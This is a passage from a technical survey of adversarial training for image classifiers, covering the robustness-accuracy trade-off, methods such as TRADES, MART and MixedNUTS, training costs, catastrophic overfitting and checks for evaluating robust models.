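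### Are the classes far enough apart?

The two classes overlap in this task, and in the striped example from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* they lie within ε of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes in image datasets are also this close. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset, alongside 2ε. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

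| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every reported distance between images of different classes is more than 2ε, so no point lies within ε of images from two classes.

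Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can then be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their classifier picks the class whose nearest possible image is closest to the input. An unaltered CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and, if the measured separation holds for all images, at least 0.212 from any other. An attack of size 0.031 can change each distance by at most that much, so the attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

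They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. One of them, Hongyang Zhang, is also the lead author of the TRADES paper.

But the proof uses every possible image of each class, while a network learns from a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows how much this matters by proving a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of tasks. In each task, one fragile feature always has the same sign as the label. A set of robust features also determines the label, but by a rule that differs from task to task. A classifier that uses the rule has 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning algorithm reaches 100% clean accuracy by using the fragile feature. Yet every learning algorithm has less than 51% robust accuracy on average across the family. With 40 robust features that can each be +1 or −1, there are about a trillion combinations, and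 a training set of 50,000 examples gives the label for almost none of them.

Photographs follow far more regular rules than this, so robust image classification may still be learnable. The theorem shows only that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee that one can be learned.

### A cost that comes from limited data

Yang and colleagues' results point to a problem of learning from limited data. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of training images under ten-step PGD. On test images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could therefore be both accurate and robust, but only on the images it had trained on. Its clean accuracy dropped 16.3 points between training and test images, compared with 6.2 points for an ordinary network.

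*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, explains how adversarial examples with correct labels can make a model less accurate. This can happen even in a linear model with three inputs. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example has inputs (0, 0, 1) and output 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1).

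A second correct example, with inputs (1, 1, 0) and output 1, can stand in for an adversarial example. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). If the inputs are uncorrelated with an average of zero, and the squares of the first and second inputs average 1 and 10, the model's average squared error rises from 1 before the extra example to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75 after it. The extra example brought the first weight closer to its true value, but it also gave weight to the second input, where an error of the same size in the weight adds ten times as much to the average squared error.

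Robust self-training, the method that Carmon and colleagues used to add unlabelled photographs, avoids this. In the linear version, the model must fit both examples while staying as close as possible to the ordinary model's predictions on unlabelled inputs. The second feature varies more across those inputs, so the method puts most of the correction on the first weight. The weights become about (0.91, 0.09, 1), with an error of 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never has a higher error on unaltered inputs than the ordinary model, and that an attack doesn't raise its error. The proof assumes a linear model, outputs without noise, unlimited unlabelled inputs, and attacks that never change the right answer.

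They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with the same 500,000 unlabelled photographs that Carmon and colleagues used. The attack was PGD-20 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

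The extra images also help ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between PGD training and ordinary training when both use them. By that comparison, the extra images reduced the clean accuracy lost to PGD training from 7.9 points to 4.6. The true reduction may be smaller, because the figures for PGD training without extra images match those Mądry and colleagues had published for an older network.

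The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the attack. When the attacker could rotate and shift images instead of changing pixel values, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

The effect of training set size is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. A theoretical study by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, suggests that these findings could both be right. In that study, the drop first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, unless the attacker can make changes large enough to alter the true class.

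### A loss that penalises correct probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute part of the trade-off to the training loss. The usual loss compares the network's output on an attacked image with the right answer for the original image. This is reasonable for the predicted class, which a small change shouldn't alter, but it also pushes the network to give the same probabilities everywhere within ε of the original, even where the true probabilities differ.

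Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat is 0.9, and an allowed change lowers it to 0.7 by blurring the ears. A network that correctly outputs 0.7 for the altered image has a KL divergence of 0.116 from the original probabilities, while one that wrongly outputs 0.9 has a divergence of zero, so training favours the wrong answer. Pang and colleagues propose comparing the output with the true probabilities for the altered image instead, and call the result the self-consistent robust error (SCORE). A network that outputs the true probabilities then has an error of zero.

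For real photographs nobody knows the true probabilities, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. However, if the KL divergence is replaced with a proper distance, the usual robust error R puts limits on it:

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

C is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within ε. Lowering R helps at first, but once R is below C, lowering it further raises the minimum possible SCORE. In a one-dimensional example with known probabilities, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise once R fell below roughly that value.

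Replacing the KL divergence in the training loss with squared error gave modest gains on a ResNet-18. For TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 81.47% to 83.75%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.14% to 49.57%. For PGD training, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2. These figures are averages over five runs, but the squared-error networks were also trained with a lower learning rate and a cap on the loss.

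They reported larger gains with a million generated images. A WRN-28-10 reached 88.6% clean accuracy, compared with 86.0% for an earlier network with the same architecture and number of generated images, and the two had about the same robust accuracy. But about 2.0 of those 2.6 points came from lowering β from 6 to 3, which might also have raised clean accuracy with the original loss.

The size of C determines how much of the trade-off this explains. If nearly all photographs still clearly show their original class after a change of 8/255, C is small and there is little to correct. Pang and colleagues also accept that some trade-off remains even under their definition when data is limited.

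### The measured cost

*VanillaBench*, by Niklas Bunzel, measures the loss in clean accuracy across 186 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. It subtracts an ordinary network's clean accuracy from that of each robust network. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for three choices of ordinary network.

| Dataset and limit | Robust networks | Best ordinary network | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
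|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparing an adversarially trained network with the best ordinary network overstates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the networks differ in more than their training method. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 99.50%, but a WRN-28-10 with ordinary training scores 96.0%. An adversarially trained WRN-28-10 would therefore be 3.5 points behind the best network even if adversarial training did not lower its accuracy.

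The matched comparison is fairer, but Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for 94 of the networks and used that of a related architecture instead. This seems to have introduced an error for CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has 75.13% clean accuracy, which *VanillaBench* lists as 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart, a WRN-40-8. That implies the counterpart scores 95.34%, which is the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A WRN-28-10 with ordinary training scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the true gap is probably closer to 6 points. The average of 17.47 is therefore too high. The 13.96 for exact matches is more reliable, although it covers only ten networks.

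Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%, which is consistent with the networks' published results.

Other choices make the cost look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust networks on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) and CIFAR-100 used extra training data, which would also have helped the ordinary networks. The ordinary ImageNet figures come from older training recipes, and newer recipes give higher accuracy.

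With those reservations, the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has become much smaller. The ten most robust networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, about two percentage points below ordinary WideResNets. Several of them trained on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images, which fits the view that much of the drop comes from limited data.

The choice of loss also affects clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD training, TRADES and MART, three times each. The table compares their averages with the ordinary accuracies from *VanillaBench*, 93.02% for ResNet-18 and 96.0% for WRN-28-10.

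| Network | Training | Clean | Cost in points | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 82.92% | 10.1 | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 13.4 | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 77.93% | 15.1 | 46.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | PGD training | 87.49% | 8.5 | 50.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 10.7 | 51.88% |
| WRN-28-10 | MART | 82.78% | 13.2 | 50.89% |

Compared with PGD training, TRADES gained 0.9 points under AutoAttack but lost 2.1 to 3.3 points of clean accuracy. MART lost about five points of clean accuracy and gained nothing under AutoAttack. K-winners-take-all lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points on a ResNet-18 without adversarial training, but that network had no robustness against the attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

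### Along the trade-off curve or beyond it

A method can raise clean accuracy by giving up robustness, so a real improvement has to be judged on both. To do this, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, plot each possible set of weights for a given architecture by its loss on clean inputs and its loss under attack. The trade-off curve consists of the points where neither loss can fall without the other rising. They trace it by minimising a weighted sum of the two losses at different weightings.

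Changing β in TRADES has much the same effect, moving a network along such a curve. A better method would raise one accuracy without lowering the other, and generalisation techniques can sometimes do this. One such technique is dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. When Yang and colleagues added it to TRADES with β = 3, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 46.63% to 49.01%. With PGD training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

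### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine two finished networks without retraining either. If g is the output of an ordinary network and h that of a robust one, the mixed score for class i is

(1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x)

with α between 0.5 and 1. The method relies on robust networks being much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The ordinary network can be very confident in a wrong answer, so Bai and colleagues use only its predicted class, which gets a probability of 1.

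Suppose α = 0.6, and an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the ordinary network gives "dog" a score of 1. The robust network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05, so the mixed scores are 0.54 for "cat" and 0.43 for "dog", and the answer is still right. Mixing can also correct the robust network's mistakes on clean pictures. If the robust network scores a clean picture of a dog as 0.5 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and the ordinary network gives "dog" a score of 1, the mixed scores are 0.30 for "cat" and 0.64 for "dog".

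The mixture fails under attack when the robust network is right but unsure. If the robust network gives 0.6 to "cat", the correct answer, and 0.3 to "dog", the fooled ordinary network would make the mixture choose "dog" by 0.58 to 0.36. Bai and colleagues therefore adjust the robust network's logits, using a formula with three settings, to widen the gap between its confidence when it is right and its confidence when it is wrong.

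On CIFAR-100, the mixture has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, which are 7.86 points higher and 0.87 points lower than those of the best robust network without mixing. Its clean and robust accuracies are 95.19% and 69.71% on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet. The mixture uses only the ordinary network's predicted class, which blocks that network's gradient, so Bai and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack with adaptive attacks that get around this.

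This is a much better trade-off than changing β gives, but the mixture has to run two networks on every image. Its clean accuracy also depends on the ordinary network, which can be larger and trained on more data. The mixture avoids much of the loss in clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that a single network can be both accurate and robust.

### Two attempts from 2026

Wang and colleagues looked for images on which adversarial training lowers accuracy without adding robustness. They picked out the training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Reducing the training attack on these boundary images to 0.8/255, or dropping it, hardly changed the final network's robustness, and the weaker attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other correctly classified images greatly reduced robustness.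 The experiment used only unaltered versions of the images that the network already misclassified, a choice that the MART paper had found harmful.

The RAAT method uses a weaker attack on boundary images and adds a consistency term to the loss. To compute the term, RAAT attacks two randomly altered copies of an image, such as crops, and blends the results. The term trains the network so that its output on the blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies.

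On ResNet-18, RAAT scored 83.69% on clean images and 47.94% under AutoAttack, 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than PGD training. On WRN-28-10, it matched PGD training's clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points. An earlier method with a similar consistency term came within 0.3 points of RAAT on both measures on ResNet-18, a gap about the size of the variation between runs. RAAT therefore seems to improve slightly on PGD training's trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it recovers little of the ten points of clean accuracy that a ResNet-18 loses through adversarial training.

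Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attributes part of the trade-off to the usual final layer, which multiplies features by weights. In an ordinary ImageNet network, the features point about 67° away from the weights for the right class, so the class score is much smaller than if they were aligned. Shifting the features directly against the weights by 10% of the features' length therefore lowers the score by about 25%. If the layer instead measured the distance to a typical example of the same length at a similar angle, the same shift could alter that distance by only about 8%. The lower sensitivity limits an attacker but also makes real differences between classes harder to detect.

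Replacing the final layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. Three other CIFAR-10 networks gained 1.6 to 5.6 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.1 to 2.5 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the gains in robust accuracy were mostly smaller, at 0.4 to 1.8 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

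These robust accuracies come from Wang's own set of attacks rather than standard AutoAttack. A stronger adaptive attack could reduce the gains in robustness, but the loss of clean accuracy would remain.

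## Compute, tuning and choice of method in practice

PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART all generate an adversarial example for every training image, which accounts for most of their computation. Faster versions use fewer attack steps, but with some of them the model can lose all its robustness partway through training.

### Cost per training step

A forward pass runs images through the network, and a backward pass computes gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues measure training compute in units of one forward pass. A backward pass takes about two units if it computes gradients for the weights, but about one if it computes them only for the pixels. An ordinary training step therefore takes 1 + 2 = 3 units, and each attack step takes 1 + 1 = 2.

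For TRADES with K = 10 attack steps, the count is 20 units for the attack and 1 for the clean output it needs. The loss then takes two forward passes, one on the clean images and one on the attacked copies, and a backward pass through both. These add 6 units, for a total of 27. The table uses the same counting for the other methods.

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in units | K = 10 | Relative to ordinary |
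|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PGD training | K + 1 | K + 1 | 2K + 3 | 23 | 7.7 |
| MART | K + 2 | K + 2 | 2K + 6 | 26 | 8.7 |
| TRADES | K + 3 | K + 2 | 2K + 7 | 27 | 9.0 |

Measured training times roughly agree with the count. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report 780 minutes for ordinary training of a WRN-32-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD training with K = 7. PGD training therefore took 6.9 times as long, compared with 5.7 times by the count. On a ResNet-18, *AFD* (2024) lists 6 seconds per pass through the data for ordinary training, 37 for PGD training and 53 for TRADES.

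TRADES often takes longer than the count suggests. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* measured 1.51 times the time of PGD training per batch, compared with 1.17 times in the table, probably because some code runs the clean images through the network again at every attack step. With K = 10, this raises the compute to 36 units, which is 1.57 times that of PGD training and 12 times that of ordinary training. It would also explain the times in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), where a WRN-34-10 took 3 hours 9 minutes with ordinary training and 35 hours 25 minutes with TRADES, or 11.2 times as long. Storing the clean output once would avoid most of the extra compute.

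Measured training times for MART are scarce. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) gives 147.7 minutes for MART with ten attack steps and 158.8 minutes for PGD training with seven. By the count, MART should have taken about 243 minutes, so the reported figure is probably wrong or comes from a run with fewer steps.

The count is also less reliable on fast hardware. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds per pass for ordinary training of a ResNet-50 and 123.85 seconds for PGD training with K = 20. That is a ratio of 6.4, while the count gives 14.3. Fixed overhead such as loading images may explain the difference, since it takes up a larger share of ordinary training time.

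### Cost after training

PGD training, TRADES and MART change only the values of the weights, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one. K-winners-take-all adds a selection step to every layer each time the network classifies an image. Xiao and colleagues expect no significant extra computation but give no measured times.

On graphics processors, selecting the k largest values may take longer than expected. *Towards Scalable Distributed Training of Deep Learning on Public Cloud Clusters* (2020) found exact selection very slow and attributed this to irregular memory access. *Prof-K* (2026) found that selection time depends on the number of values and hardly at all on k, so lowering γ wouldn't make a k-WTA network faster. Both studies used much larger lists than a layer of a CIFAR-10 network, so they don't show how large the slowdown would be there.

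### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues removed most of the extra cost by using each backward pass twice. One pass through the network can give the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so their method updates the weights and the attack together:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current change δ, starting from zero for the first batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get both gradients.
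3. Update the weights, then move δ by ε in the direction of the pixel gradient's sign and correct any value beyond the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch m times, then keep δ as the starting point for the next batch.

Dividing the number of passes through the data by m keeps the total computation constant. With m = 8 on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The network scored 85.96% on clean images and 46.33% under PGD-20 with ten restarts, compared with 87.25% and 45.53% for PGD training with seven steps. Raising m to 10 lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points without improving robustness.

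### Single-step training with a random start

Models trained with FGSM had failed against PGD, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that a small change could make FGSM training work. They start from a random perturbation within ε, take one step of size 1.25ε, and clip any value beyond ε back to the limit. Each pass through the data takes about as much compute as two passes of standard training.

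The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. All the networks used the same architecture and fast training techniques.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
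| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A step of 2ε always moves a value to the limit, wherever it starts, while a step of 1.25ε leaves about three values in eight inside it. Wong and colleagues suggest that training fails when it never includes these intermediate changes.

"Fast is better than free" describes the method as just as effective as PGD training, but in this table PGD training is 4.6 points more robust. The paper's best-known result, 45% accuracy under PGD after six minutes of training, also owes much to general techniques: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same techniques, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes.

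*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on a ResNet-18, with three runs each. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. NuAT and LIET are newer single-step methods. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |
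| PGD training, no averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| Single step, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |

The single-step methods use averaged weights, so the first row is the fair comparison. LIET comes within half a point of it and takes 37% as long. LIET was also close on CIFAR-100, with 26.64% against 26.90%, but NuAT fell to 14.41% there, so a method that does well on CIFAR-10 may not do well on harder datasets.

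Some methods also save time while keeping a multi-step attack. *Ignition Phase* replaces the first 10 to 30 of 100 passes with ordinary training, which saves 8% to 25% of the time. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes stopping the attack on an image soon after it succeeds. In tests reported in *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude*, this cut TRADES training from 456 to 234 minutes and lowered accuracy under a 20-step CW attack by only 0.5 points.

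### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained with a single-step attack can do well for many epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness to PGD within a single epoch. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes robust overfitting, which also affects multi-step training, as a gradual decline.

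Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a collapse during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. In a repeat run measured more often, most of the fall took 75 batches, while clean accuracy rose. The training attack also stopped pointing in a harmful direction. The cosine between its direction and PGD's, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.

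Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* that, after the collapse, the one-step attack turned most of the misclassified training images into correctly classified ones. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016.

The training loss barely changes when a network's robustness collapses. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust network to a collapsed one. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Minimising the loss therefore does little to move the weights back to the robust ones.

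### Recent remedies

Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights. After every update, the average w̄ moves slightly towards the current weights w:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

This average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five passes through CIFAR-10, so a sudden drift hardly affects it at first. After each pass, the method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the method replaces the current weights with the average.

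Pan combined the rule with a single-step loss that, like adversarial logit pairing, penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching PGD training with about half the compute. With so few runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with the rule could still be as high as 53%.

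The rule also has to trigger quickly. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed it by one pass, by which time the average had already drifted, and the network ended at 7.94%. The rule doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too. In another run, validation accuracy under PGD stayed high while robustness on test images collapsed, so the final network still needs a separate test.

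Other remedies change the attack or the loss. *SORA* groups earlier work into methods that add randomness, methods that penalise unstable behaviour, and methods that adapt the step size. The second group includes the method in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which penalises abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss falls under attack when it should rise. The paper reports that this prevents collapse with negligible extra computation. The method may not prevent collapse on harder data. In Pan's comparison, a version of it averaged 8.74% on Tiny ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.65, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

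### What the user can adjust

| Setting | Effect of raising it | Choices known to fail |
|---|---|---|
| ε during training | More robustness to large changes, lower clean accuracy | On MNIST, relying on the network beyond its training limit of 0.3 |
| K, the number of attack steps | Higher robust accuracy, lower clean accuracy, longer training | One step from the clean image, or one step of 2ε |
| β in TRADES | Higher robust accuracy, lower clean accuracy | Low values with small batches or many classes, which can give false robustness |
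| β in MART | A smaller effect on robust accuracy than in TRADES | Choosing β by PGD-20 alone |
| γ in k-WTA | Above about 0.1, lower measured robustness and little change in clean accuracy | Relying on any value for robustness, since direct attacks broke the defence |

When Wong and colleagues trained on ImageNet with an ε of 4/255 instead of 2/255, clean accuracy fell from 60.90% to 55.45%. Robust accuracy, measured at the same ε used in training, was 43.43% at 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255.

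Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with K = 2 and K = 7 PGD steps. Using seven steps instead of two raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 17.08% to 22.76%, but lowered clean accuracy from 67.94% to 59.87% and increased training time from 2,053 to 5,157 minutes.

The matched comparisons showed that weight decay and the stopping point can matter as much as these settings, so it makes sense to fix both before tuning β.

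### Attacks outside the training limit

Training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to larger ones. Accuracy drops steeply even within that limit. In the k-WTA paper's tests, the accuracy of a PGD-trained ReLU network nearly halved as the changes grew from 1/255 to 8/255.

Training against ℓ∞ changes gives at best partial protection against ℓ2 changes. Under the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change 254 values by 8/255 each, which stays within the ℓ∞ limit used in training, but can also change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times that limit. Only ℓ2 changes of up to 8/255, or 0.031, are certain to stay within the ℓ∞ limit.

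Patches go further beyond the limit on how much each value can change. An attacker who can replace a 5-by-5-pixel square controls only 75 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but can change each by up to 1, about 32 times the limit. None of the four methods trains against such changes.

Rotations and shifts can move every pixel, so they break the ℓ∞ limit on how much each pixel's value may change. Training can include them, but this takes longer. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, training with TRADES took 49 hours 36 minutes when it covered both kinds of attack, 40% longer than for ℓ∞ changes alone.

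Common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog involve no attacker, but they can change an image by far more than 8/255. The usual test is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) uses it to test adversarially trained networks without further training. AutoAttack doesn't measure robustness to corruptions, so a system that will face bad weather or use poor cameras needs both tests.

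### Checking a trained model

The following checks go from cheap to expensive, and a failure at any stage makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Write down the threat model.** Fix ε, the distance and what the attacker knows before running any attack, and keep the test images out of all tuning decisions.
2. **Run FGSM, then PGD with 10, 50 and several hundred steps.** Accuracy should fall and then level off. Very short attacks are unsafe here: in Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the model.
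3. **Vary ε.** *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. A much larger value should be added, at which accuracy should drop to zero. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines into ensembles, can give the whole curve at once.
4. **Run all four parts of AutoAttack.** For PGD training and TRADES, the result is usually 3 to 5 points below PGD-20. A much larger gap suggests masking. One fast method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, SSAT, scored 51.70% under PGD-20 and 38.33% under AutoAttack.
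5. **Look at Square Attack separately.** If it succeeds on images that the gradient attacks missed, the gradients are probably unreliable.
6. **Design an adaptive attack for anything unusual.** A network with jumps, randomness or an extra processing step needs one even if it passes AutoAttack.
7. **Train again with other random seeds.** Single-step training with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 points under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's runs, so one good network says little about the method.

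### Which method suits which aim

TRADES is the best default for small ℓ∞ changes on data like CIFAR-10, where Gowal et al. and others found a small but consistent advantage over PGD training. The best-supported values of β are around 5 or 6. Suitable extra images, if available, will help more than any change to the loss.

PGD training is the better choice when clean accuracy matters more, when simple code matters, or when there are many classes and no time to tune β. Using a slightly larger ε in training can recover most of the gain from TRADES. With a small compute budget, a recent single-step method such as LIET is reasonable, provided the user averages the weights and checks for collapse after every epoch.

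MART is harder to recommend. It takes nearly as much compute as TRADES, and its apparent advantage under PGD mostly disappears under AutoAttack. It came first on Tiny ImageNet, so it may be worth trying on data with many classes, using AutoAttack to compare the results. K-winners-take-all is not useful as a defence.

Sometimes none of the four is suitable. If nobody has a reason to attack the classifier, ordinary training takes less compute and gives higher accuracy. If attackers can use patches or replace the image, a limit of 8/255 doesn't cover their attacks. And if an attacker needs to succeed only once, even the best CIFAR-10 networks are inadequate, since they misclassify about a quarter of attacked images. Such a system needs other safeguards, such as human review or a second source of information.

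A user who needs a guarantee can use a certified defence, which proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. For small networks, a solver can check this exactly. Wong and colleagues verified 96.7% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 for a PGD-trained network, but the calculation became too large at ε = 0.3. Randomised smoothing works on larger networks by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking a vote, which makes every prediction slower. Shafahi and colleagues cite an early ImageNet result of 12% certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 3, which they consider roughly equivalent to an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255.
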